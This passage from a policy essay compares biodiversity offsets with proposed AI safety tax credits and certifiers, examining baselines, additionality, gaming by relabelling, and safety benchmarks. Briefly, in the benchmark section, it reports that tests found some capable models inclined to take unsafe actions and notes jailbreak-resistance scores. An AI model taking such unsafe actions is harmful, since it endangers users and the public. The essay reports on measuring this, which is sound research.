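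The stricter treatment of off-site gains also gives developers a reason to keep the work on their own sites. By September 2025 landholders had registered 112 offset projects covering more than 4,000 hectares, but as of June developers had bought less than 2% of the registered land. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues blame the low sales on the uneven standards and point out that the United States made the same mistake with wetlands until 2008. Another reason, according to Duffus, is that the scoring lets a small area of good habitat replace a larger area of poor habitat, so many large developments can meet the target without buying anything.

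### Public registers

A good public register would let outsiders do some of the checking. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Biodiversity offsets create dangerous incentives* (2022) reports that almost no such registers exist for offsets. Without one, nobody can tell whether a developer's offset is on land that was already protected, or whether two developers have claimed the same woodland. Kujala, Maron and colleagues (2022), in *Credible biodiversity offsetting needs public national registers to confirm no net loss*, also say it is difficult to judge whether offset schemes work because clear and reliable information is lacking.

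The American register of wetland banks is one of the better ones, but Maron and colleagues describe missing files, data of uneven quality and requirements that vary between places. In other schemes, researchers can find the offset but not the damage it was meant to compensate for, or they can find both but assessors measured them in different ways. Researchers can't tell whether these trades achieved no net loss, even if the offset site is thriving.

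A register like Victoria's mainly prevents fraud in the trade, such as selling a credit twice, but it doesn't show that the vegetation improved. If a register also includes exact boundaries and dates, researchers can use it to estimate how much of the gain was additional. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* calls for more transparency for this reason.

### Why weak rules last

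According to Maron and colleagues, researchers have known how to fix most of these problems for more than a decade, and schemes would have improved more if ignorance were the only obstacle. They think the main obstacle is political. Developers want cheap offsets and already have influence over the rules, and monitoring and enforcement make up a substantial part of the cost.

Sellers can't be relied on to demand strict standards, because landholders and brokers also benefit from easy entry and low paperwork. Once a market exists, they can lobby to protect it. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues cite Australia's soil carbon credits. The government loosened the entry rules in 2021 under pressure from lobbyists, then issued a large number of credits, mostly for gains that researchers later attributed to changes in rainfall. Buyers and sellers can both be satisfied with a worthless certificate, and the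 people who lose from it aren't part of the negotiation.

England's experience fits this argument fairly well. The timeline *How England got to mandatory biodiversity net gain* records that researchers warned ministers in an open letter in 2022, two years before the scheme became compulsory, that councils lacked the money and skills to oversee it. The government has since narrowed the scheme, announcing in October 2026 an exemption for housing on previously developed sites of up to 1.5 hectares, whatever their value for wildlife. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, objects in *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) that such sites can be very rich in species; one former oil refinery has 3,200.

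But a government that sincerely wanted more houses might create the same exemption without any lobbying, so the exemption is weak evidence about motives. Schemes do sometimes improve. The United States equalised its wetland standards, France introduced a public register, and England chose a fixed baseline after seeing what went wrong in Australia. Developers' influence probably explains why improvement is slow and uneven.

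### Private certifiers for AI companies

Several writers have proposed that private bodies check AI companies' safety, because governments lack the expertise and move too slowly. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) suggest that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and require each company to buy the services of a private regulator. These regulators would compete for customers under government oversight.

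The plan differs from self-regulation because the government sets the goals. But companies would still choose and pay the bodies that check them, as the Gujarat factories did. Clark and Hadfield recognise the danger of capture. They discuss two cases where private or shared oversight went badly: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find more encouraging examples in medical devices and British legal services.

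*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators in such a market. In the model, paying them a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $1 million per company and the bounty is $3 million. A company that sees it has a thorough regulator will behave safely, so the regulator catches nothing and loses $1 million. A careless regulator also catches nothing but spends nothing on testing, so regulators stop testing and companies stop being careful.

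Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is 3 million, a thorough regulator keeps 2 million after its costs. A careless one keeps all 3 million unless the government discovers what it missed, in which case it gets nothing. With these numbers, testing properly pays better only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked on a similar principle, and it also required someone else to repeat the measurements. Private regulators could therefore reduce how much expertise a government needs, but the government would still need some of its own.

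*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify that an AI developer meets a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's AI could no longer sue the developer in the usual way. Certificates would cover whole companies because developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

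The proposal's safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient would need to be strong, because a lenient certificate would count as much in court as a strict one, and victims would bear the losses if the certifier was wrong. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more optimistic about certification, because companies want to earn the trust of customers and investors. That motive should help when customers can tell a good certifier from a bad one.

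The most detailed recent plan for outside evaluators is a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

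*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. Licensing would let the government check evaluators' competence in advance and remove bad ones. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and could lose their certification, and many of them still invented readings. Licensing is probably worthwhile only if someone also repeats some of the tests. Similarly, the rule on fees would stop a company from paying only for favourable results, but not from hiring a different evaluator the following year.

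*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft. The company knows a great deal about testing AI, but the law would also apply to it, much as offset rules apply to a property developer who advises on them.

| Plan | Who pays the certifier | Who selects it | What it attests |
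|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield | The AI company | The company, from regulators the government oversees | An outcome the government has set |
| Bova and colleagues | The government, in addition to any fee from the company | The company | A procedure: that the company developed its AI safely |
| Ball | Presumably the developer, since certifiers would compete on cost | The developer, which can also stay out | A procedure: that the developer met the standard of care |
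| Anthropic's draft bill | The company, for a fee that can't depend on the result | Probably the company, from a government register | An outcome: whether a model poses a listed risk |

None of these certifiers would attest that the company acted because of the reward. This doesn't matter for a compulsory safety rule, since the public is equally protected whether a company tests its models out of conscience or fear of a fine. It matters more under Ball's plan, because a developer that already met the standard would gain legal protection without doing anything new. If a government paid for AI safety credits based on such certificates, that developer would also be paid without doing anything new.

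## The proposed AI safety credits and their reference points

Most proposals for AI safety credits would work through the tax system, paying developers for safety research or customers for choosing safer products. A small number of chatbot users also donate to AI safety charities to make up for their subscriptions, which looks more like a biodiversity offset. All of these need a reference point, and the proposals use very different ones.

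### A tax credit for spending more than last year

The most precise proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, would give AI developers a tax credit equal to 25% of their spending on security research and responsible development. The technology advocacy group began pressing Republicans in Congress to adopt it in March 2025, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

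To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on eligible research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public safety policy covering matters such as risk assessment and incident response. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Eligible research is defined broadly, and includes protection against hackers and work on making AI systems follow human values, but also data privacy, fairness, governance and "human-AI collaboration".

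The reference point is the developer's own spending in the previous year. The developer sets this reference point itself, because it decides how much to spend and, within whatever definitions the IRS adopts, how much of that spending to call safety research.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives an example for the same group. An imaginary developer called Matrix has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research, so its credit is 25% of $40 million, or $10 million. The previous year's spending determines only whether Matrix qualifies, and the formula doesn't subtract it from the $40 million.

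The example is unclear about what Matrix receives. A tax credit of $10 million normally cuts a company's tax bill by $10 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as income that becomes exempt from tax, which at the 21% federal corporate rate would save Matrix only $2.1 million. The calculations below assume an ordinary tax credit, since the proposal calls it a credit. For developers that make a loss and owe no tax, Haykel suggests the credit could be refundable or tradable.

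### What the previous-year rule would pay for

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year and has already decided to spend $150 million this year. It qualifies, and its credit under the formula is 25% of $150 million, or $37.5 million, even though the credit has not changed anything the developer does.

Suppose another developer also spent 100 last year and plans to spend 100 in each of the next two years. It doesn't qualify in either year, because its spending doesn't rise. If it moves 40 from the first year to the second, so that it spends 60 and then 140, it qualifies in the second year and receives 35. It still spends 200 in total, but delays some of its safety research by a year.

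| Spending, after 100 last year | Credit under the published formula | Credit if only the increase counted | Extra safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, already planned | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 100, then 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, then 140 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| 101 instead of 100 | 25.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. A developer that was going to spend 100 can collect 25.25 by spending 1 more, and can do the same next year. This pays better over two years than moving money around, and it is much simpler. A developer could also cut its safety budget from 100 to 50, lose the credit for one year, and then collect it every year afterwards as spending rose to 51, 52 and 53.

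Haykel says the rule ensures that the credit pays for new research rather than existing work. It would do that reasonably well for a company whose safety budget would otherwise stay flat or fall. But AI companies have been growing very quickly, and a growing company's safety budget can rise every year while becoming a smaller share of its total budget. A developer that raises safety spending from 100 to 120 while its total budget grows from 1,000 to 3,000 qualifies, even though safety's share has fallen from 10% to 4%.

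Paying only for the increase would remove most of the reward for a token rise, as the third column shows. It would still pay the developer that had already planned to spend 150 and reward the one that delayed its research.

### The base rules of the US research credit

Congress has been trying to solve this problem for ordinary research since 1981. The base amount in the American research credit is a crediting baseline because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), it is supposed to approximate what a firm would have spent without the credit.

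The first version paid 25% of a firm's spending above a base, which was its average spending over the previous three years, but spending more this year raised the base for the next three. If a firm spends an extra $100 this year, it gets $25 now, but its base is $33.33 higher in each of the next three years, which costs it $8.33 a year in lost credit, or $25 altogether. As long as the firm keeps spending above its base, it gains only the use of the $25 in the meantime.

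In 1989 Congress replaced this with a base that a firm couldn't raise by doing more research. The "regular" credit now pays 20% of research spending above a fixed percentage of the firm's recent sales. For older firms, that percentage is based on their ratio of research spending to sales between 1984 and 1988. But the base can't be less than half of current research spending, and nearly all firms are at that limit, so they get 20% of half their research spending, or 10% of the total.

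Most firms that claim the credit use a simpler alternative:

credit = 14% × (this year's research − half of the average over the previous three years)

This handles the second developer's trick rather well. If the developer has been spending 100 a year and continues, it gets 14% × (100 − 50) = 7 each year. If it spends 60 and then 140 before returning to 100, it gets 1.4 and then about 13.5, a total of 14.9 instead of 14. But the year of high spending stays in its average, and by the fifth year it has lost the extra 0.9, so moving money between years only slightly changes when it receives the credit.

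However, the formula pays a firm 7 a year for doing what it did before. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the research credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit of about 8.2% on all research. The credit still has this problem after more than 40 years of revisions, even though it covers a type of spending that tax officials know well.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit still raises research spending by between 8.6% and 34.3%, depending on how strongly firms respond to lower costs. A flat credit for AI safety research might also be worth having, even if much of the money went to work that companies would have done anyway. Companies might respond less to it, though, because they keep much of the profit from ordinary research, while the benefits of safety research go largely to other people.

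### Credits for safety research and for safer products

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a wider set of tax measures. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They want a special credit for safety research, a second credit for customers who buy safer AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe. The recovered money would pay for public safety work.

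According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, companies could claim the research credit for verifiable spending on things like training staff in secure design, testing systems against attack, and finding out how an AI reaches its decisions. The credit is modelled on the American tax credit for orphan drugs, which are medicines for diseases too rare to be profitable. The draft acknowledged that drug research has clear regulatory endpoints and AI safety doesn't. It proposed starting with broad categories of spending and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour spending on capability.

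Defining a category of eligible spending is a sensible way to start a subsidy, but it doesn't establish what a developer would have spent without the credit. If the credit covers everything in the category, its reference point is effectively zero, and the developer that already planned to spend 150 gets credit for all 150. Taking benefits back after a serious failure would give a company a reason to care whether its safety work was any good, but it wouldn't show whether the company would have done the work without the credit.

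The reference point for the customer credit is instead a set of certification standards. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% on each token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge) for people and businesses that use a certified AI service. The service would have to meet standards for things like resistance to attack and safeguards against autonomous misuse, and the certifying body would update the criteria once or twice a year. Narotzki says the standards meant in the 2025 draft were those from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency.

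A standard is better than last year's budget as a reference point in one respect, because a developer can't make it easier to pass by being careless first. But the credit would still reward developers who already met the standard, and it adds customers as a second group whose behaviour might not change.

Suppose 100 businesses each spend $10,000 a year on AI, and 80 of them already use a service that meets the standard. A 10% credit leads 10 more to switch. The government pays $1,000 to each of 90 businesses, so the 10 switches cost $9,000 each. If every major service already met the standard, the credit would only subsidize AI use. The cost would be easier to justify if the credit also led developers to improve their products, as Arbel hopes. He points out that foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

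Price differences between AI services may be too large for a 10% credit to matter much. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* quotes prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. If only Fable 5 were certified, the credit would reduce its prices to $9 and $45, still more than six times those of GLM 5.2. Customers who mainly want cheap AI would ignore the credit. It would work better between products with similar prices.

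### Donations to offset a chatbot subscription

Some people who pay for a chatbot worry that their money helps a company build dangerous AI, so they donate to AI safety organisations to compensate. One user who expected to pay $480 over two years decided to give $240 to each of two organisations. The user chose this one-to-one ratio for convenience rather than calculating it.

It is possible to attempt a calculation. Suppose a dollar of revenue adds $7 to an AI company's value, and the company then raises and spends 10% of that increase. A subscription costing $240 a year adds 240 × 7 × 0.1 = $168 to AI spending. If the leading companies spend $66 billion a year between them, and $3 billion of safety work would cancel out the harm, the subscriber owes:

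168 ÷ 66 billion × 3 billion ≈ $7.60

This is about 3 cents for each dollar of subscription. One version of the calculation that allowed for wide uncertainty about the inputs gave a median of 6 cents and an average of 87 cents. The average is much higher because there is a small chance that the true debt is very large.

The $3 billion figure is the weak point, because nobody knows how much safety work would cancel out the harm from AI companies, or whether any amount of money could. People even disagree about whether customers' payments increase or reduce that harm, since some think that steady income from customers might make a company less reckless than dependence on investors would. In biodiversity offsetting, a developer who clears two hectares of woodland can dispute what the land was worth, but not that the woodland was lost.

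Additionality is also a problem here. If someone already gives $1,000 a year to safety charities and calls $240 of it an offset, the charities get no extra money. And if an organisation isn't short of funds, an extra donation may not lead to extra work. Donors are at least unusually well placed to judge whether their donation is extra, because only they know what they would have given anyway.

### Subsidies and permissions

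| Scheme | What earns the credit | Reference point | Who sets the reference | What the holder receives | Does it permit harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Spending on eight kinds of research | The developer's spending last year | The developer, under IRS definitions | 25% of this year's qualifying spending | No |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel: research credit | Verifiable spending on safety research | Categories of eligible spending | Presumably the tax authority | A tax credit | No |
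| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel: customer credit | Buying a certified AI service | A safety standard | A standards or certifying body | A tax credit, perhaps 10% of the price | No |
| Subscription offset | A donation to AI safety work | The donor's guess about the harm from subscribing | The donor | A clearer conscience | Yes, in the donor's own view |

Only the subscription donations are offsets in the same sense as woodland offsets, because donors rely on them to make up for something they think is harmful. The practical danger is slight, since no regulator is involved and the sums are small, but donors who believe in the offset may subscribe to services they would otherwise have avoided.

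The tax credits don't authorize anything, since a developer can release the same AI systems with or without them. The warning from biodiversity offsets therefore applies less strongly to these proposals, and the main danger is wasted public money. The credits could still do some harm indirectly, because a company that gets $10 million back for safety research it had already planned can spend that money on making its systems more powerful.

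A scheme can easily shift from one kind to the other. Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give leading companies "streamlined regulatory compliance" and other benefits. This would be another subsidy if it meant less paperwork for the same checks. But if it meant fewer checks, a company would be trading claimed safety gains for permission, and the regulator would need to be much surer that the gains were real.

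### Whether a modest subsidy is worth gaming

Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable, and says that he and Eyal-Cohen designed audits to deal with this. But he doesn't think companies would go to much trouble to cheat. He argues that they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so designing elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputations.

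He is probably right about elaborate schemes. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on AI won't redesign its main research programme to collect a few million in tax credits. But it can relabel existing work much more easily. Suppose a company already spends $20 million a year on making its chatbot more reliable, because customers complain when it breaks. If its accountants can call this "robustness" research, a 25% credit is worth $5 million. If the paperwork costs $500,000, it would be irrational not to claim the credit. The Chinese firms that relabelled office costs as research to qualify for a tax cut did something similar.

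The company might not even be lying, because the categories in the American proposal include transparency, privacy and human-AI collaboration, and any company that sells AI to businesses will do some of this for commercial reasons. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways in which ordinary AI research comes to be called safety research. People may assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies may want to look responsible, and researchers may describe their work in terms that appeal to grantmakers. In these cases reputation encourages the relabelling instead of preventing it.

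A subsidy that is too small to be worth gaming may also be too small to change what companies do. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $100 million to use for a year, and the company expects it to produce $200 million of value if the product team gets it and $80 million if the safety team does. A 25% credit raises the value of giving it to the safety team to $105 million, so the product team still gets the chips. The credit would change the decision only if the gap between the two values were less than $25 million.

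Arbel could plausibly reply that many choices are close, and that a subsidy strengthens the people inside a company who already want to do more safety work. The orphan drug credit seems to have influenced large and wealthy companies, and hundreds of orphan drugs have been approved since it began. But when a choice is close enough for a 25% subsidy to matter, the company might have chosen safety anyway, so these are the cases where an outsider would find additionality hardest to judge.

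The requirement to publish would help somewhat, because other researchers could read the results and object if a "safety" paper was really about building a better product. But they couldn't tell from the paper whether the company would have done the work without the credit.

### Test scores as a baseline

A scheme could avoid the problems of crediting spending by crediting results instead. The obvious measure is the AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. A developer whose AI scored 60 last year and 75 this year would earn credits for the 15-point gain.

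Ren and colleagues examined whether scores like this measure safety at all. They combined the results of ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. A correlation of 100% would mean that a benchmark and the capability score ranked the models in exactly the same order. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which people used to test how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 81.5% for ANLI, a set of trick questions meant to test robustness. A developer could improve on either benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

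More capable models tended to score worse on other benchmarks. The tendency was moderate for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (correlations between −28% and −43%). It was strong for a test that gives higher scores to models with less knowledge useful for making weapons (−81% to −88%).

The negative correlations between capability and some safety benchmarks create a problem that resembles averted loss. Suppose a developer's new model would, without safety work, be much better at helping someone make a weapon, and its safety team spends a year keeping the safety score from falling. If the baseline is last year's score, the team earns no credit. To credit the work, a certifier would have to estimate how far the score would have fallen without it, and the developer would have a reason to exaggerate. A fixed baseline gives too much credit for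 benchmarks that improve with capability and too little for those that get worse.

These figures come from older models, and the results of later tests are less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most inclined to unsafe behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also capable but much less inclined to it. A developer apparently couldn't improve its score on this test just by building a more capable model. That makes the test a better candidate for a credit, although a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test measures the right thing.

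A model's safety ranking can depend heavily on the test used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that use software tools to do tasks) on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models and ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. On R-Judge, which asks a model to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records, the lowest share of any model.

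Even on a single benchmark, the scoring formula can decide the result. R-Judge's headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together. A credit scheme would still have to combine them to set a single payment, and developers would lobby for the combination that suited them.

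Correcting for capability isn't easy either. A certifier could in principle compare each model's safety score with the typical score for models of similar ability. But there are few leading developers, so the estimate of what is typical would rest on very few models and could be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

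### Promises and rivals as baselines

A company's promises can be an unreliable baseline, even if they seem fairer than its past behaviour, because the company may not keep them. In 2023 OpenAI announced that a new safety team, called Superalignment, would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that point. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never did, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips even though its total use never came close to 20%. The team lasted less than a year. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

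Both sets of tax proposals cite this episode as evidence that companies need an incentive, and it is good evidence that a promise alone may not be enough. It is less clear how a credit scheme should treat such a promise. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 to safety, delivers 2, and raises this to 10 a year later. If the baseline is what the company actually did, it earns credit for 8 units while still breaking its promise. If the baseline is what it promised, it earns nothing until it passes 20, while a rival that never promised anything earns credit from its first unit, so companies would quickly learn not to make promises.

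The promised share of the company's computing power also depends on the date of measurement. If the company's total grows from 100 units to 1,000, the 20 units it promised fall from 20% of the total to 2%. A certifier would need to know how much computing power the company had at both dates, and what kind, since 20 old chips do less work than 20 new ones.

Companies also compare themselves with their competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 separates the safeguards the company will pursue by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

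The argument for this is reasonable. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's AI, withholding similar help does less good, and a company that withholds it may just lose customers to a less careful competitor. This resembles the argument that a road builder shouldn't have to pay for weeds that would have spread anyway.

But when baselines depend on what rivals do, companies can leave much of a risk uncounted. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the yearly chance of some disaster by 1 percentage point if released alone. Releasing both raises it by only 1.2 points, because the models are useful to the same criminals. Each company can correctly say that its release adds just 0.2 points to the risk from the other's, so together they account for only 0.4 points of the 1.2-point increase.

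None of these clauses awards a credit. If a scheme did measure safety gains against rivals' models, a developer would earn more credits whenever a rival became more careless, just as a landholder earns more credits when officials assume that the surrounding forest is disappearing faster.

### Why safety has no hectare

The hectare is a crude but useful measure of nature. Two surveyors will measure the same area for a site, two hectares are twice as much as one, and a hectare will be the same size in 20 years. Multiplying the area by a condition score brings in more judgement, but the area itself stays fixed.

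AI safety has nothing comparable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. A model that fails ten times by being rude could get the same score as one that fails ten times by explaining how to make a nerve agent. The scores also don't scale like hectares. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

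Part of the problem is that harm depends on how people use an AI as well as on the AI itself. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failure rates by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate speech or toxic content. Hate and toxicity requests were also nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the estimated frequency of a harmful answer was about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity and 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. Weighting refusal rates by how common each kind of request is makes the measure better, but the weights would change whenever the users did. The measure also counts harmful answers without considering how bad each one is.

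The definition of a safe answer is also changing. Researchers have usually counted a refusal as safe, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move towards also asking whether the answer is helpful, for example by explaining why the model can't do what the user wants. A credit earned for more refusals under the old definition might not be a gain under the new one. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for risks that the designers had specified in advance. A forest assessor can miss a rare beetle but still knows roughly what a forest contains, while assessors of AI models have a less complete picture of the possible risks.

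This may be why the tax proposals count dollars or certificates instead of units of safety. Dollars are easy to add up, but they measure effort, not results. Wages made up about 70% of eligible spending under the ordinary research credit in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a firm could use the credit to pay its researchers more for the same work. An AI company that raised its safety team's salaries by 20% would appear to be doing 20% more for safety.

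A subsidy can work despite this because the government only has to decide that safety research is worth encouraging, but an offset can't, because someone has to decide how much of one thing makes up for another. If a company wanted to release a model that was slightly more useful to terrorists and offered to fund privacy research in return, a regulator would need an exchange rate between the two. With habitat, regulators can at least insist on the same type of vegetation. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to accept only work that reduces the same risk by at least as much as the model increases it, but if the company could do that work, the regulator could just require it before release.

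## Who can observe what an AI developer would have done

With a perfect measure of AI safety, a certifier would still know only how safe a developer's systems are with the credit. To decide how much of that safety to credit, it would also need to know what the developer would have done without it. There is a fairly simple argument that the certifier has to take the developer's word for this:

1. A safety gain is additional only if it would not have happened without the credit.
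2. Once a developer has the credit, nobody can watch what it does without one. A certifier has to infer this from other evidence.
3. That evidence can come from similar developers that got no credit, or from the developer's own plans and records.
4. There are few similar developers, and their circumstances change quickly, so comparing them doesn't reveal much.
5. The developer controls its own plans and records, and it earns more if they suggest that it would have done little without the credit.

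The certifier therefore has to rely on the party that benefits from its answer.

A developer that takes a credit never finds out what it would have done otherwise, so even the developer can't observe the counterfactual, though people sometimes say that it alone can. It does have better evidence than anyone else. A finance director who approved a safety project in January, before anyone had proposed a credit, can be nearly certain that the company would have gone ahead without one. One who is planning next year's budget with the credit already in it may only be able to guess. So the argument depends on how much better the developer's evidence is and whether outsiders can get it.

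### What outsiders can compare

Researchers studying Victoria's offsets had plenty of evidence from sources outside landholders' control. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* used yearly satellite maps with 25-metre pixels, going back to 1998. Landholders could not have altered these images to make the scheme look effective. The state supplied the boundaries of 398 offset parcels on 67 properties.

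| Evidence | Victorian woodland | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Record from before the credit | Satellite images of every property | Published papers, company statements and leaks |
| Similar parties without a credit | Hundreds of thousands of land parcels | A handful of companies |
| Parties that join later | Owners who volunteered about ten years later | Perhaps one or two companies, working with much newer technology |
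| Who controls the record | Government agencies | Mostly the developer |

The small number of companies is probably the hardest problem to fix. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had some of the best access of any outsider. It studied internal models and private information from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its first broad report on the risks from advanced AI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). If two of them received credits and two didn't, a single new chief executive could change the result of the comparison.

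AI companies also change much faster than land does. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024 (discussed in Kwa, 2026). A company's safety work in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what it would do in 2026. Outsiders can't easily correct for this by measuring the technology itself, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

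A certifier doesn't have to choose a single version of what would have happened. Peterson and colleagues point out that several counterfactuals are often plausible for the same piece of land, and suggest averaging them according to their probability:

weighted counterfactual = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose a developer with a credit spends $150 million on safety. The certifier thinks that without the credit, there was a 50% chance the developer would have spent $150 million anyway, a 30% chance of $120 million and a 20% chance of $100 million. The expected spending without the credit is therefore 75 + 36 + 20 = $131 million, so the certifier credits the $19 million difference.

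Weighting the possible outcomes by probability is more honest than claiming to know which would have happened, but the probabilities need a source. For a wood, they can come from how often nearby owners have cleared similar land, whereas for an AI developer they would come largely from the developer itself. If the developer persuades the certifier to swap the probabilities of 150 and 100, the weighted counterfactual falls to 116 and the credited gain rises from 19 to 34.

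### Landholders have private plans too

A farmer's intentions are as private as a company's. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* notes that data on landowners' attitudes are often missing or too expensive to collect. Even the comparison with later volunteers only partly accounted for attitudes. So private intentions aren't a completely new problem, and anyone who thinks they make AI safety credits unworkable should have similar doubts about offsets that rely on averted loss.

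Researchers can learn how landholders generally behave without knowing what any one of them was planning. If nine out of ten owners of steep, wooded land keep their trees, a certifier can give a group of such owners a reasonable amount of credit while being wrong about some of them. With five AI companies, the group is too small for such mistakes to average out.

If a certifier only wants to know about one participant, an AI company may be easier to study than a farmer. A farmer can decide to clear a wood and leave no record of it, but a company has budgets, board papers, chip requests and hundreds of employees who remember the arguments. Fortune learned about OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team from people who knew the team, without the company's help. A certifier with the legal power to demand company records could learn a lot.

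But a company can write records to influence the certifier. Once a credit exists, managers can mark every safety project "conditional on the credit", even those they have already decided to fund. Records from before anyone proposed the credit are more trustworthy, but in this industry they would soon be out of date.

### Testing a safeguard and testing a decision

AI has one large advantage over woodland in that a certifier can run the same model twice. Suppose a developer adds a filter to stop its chatbot from helping people make weapons. The certifier sends 1,000 dangerous requests with the filter on and gets 20 harmful answers. It sends the same requests with the filter off and gets 300. The filter prevented 280 harmful answers on this test, and another certifier could repeat the test to check.

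A comparison like this estimates a technical counterfactual, meaning how the same AI system would behave without a given safeguard. It could partly solve the problem that safety scores tend to fall as models become more capable. Suppose last year's model scored 60, and the new one scores 60 with its safeguards and 40 without them. The certifier can measure the 20-point gain directly instead of relying on the developer's forecast of how far the score would have dropped.

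Comparing a model with and without a safety measure works well for a filter, which someone can switch off. It is harder for safety work that is part of the model's training, because the certifier would need another version of the model trained without it. The developer may have kept a suitable earlier version, but if not, training one could be very expensive.

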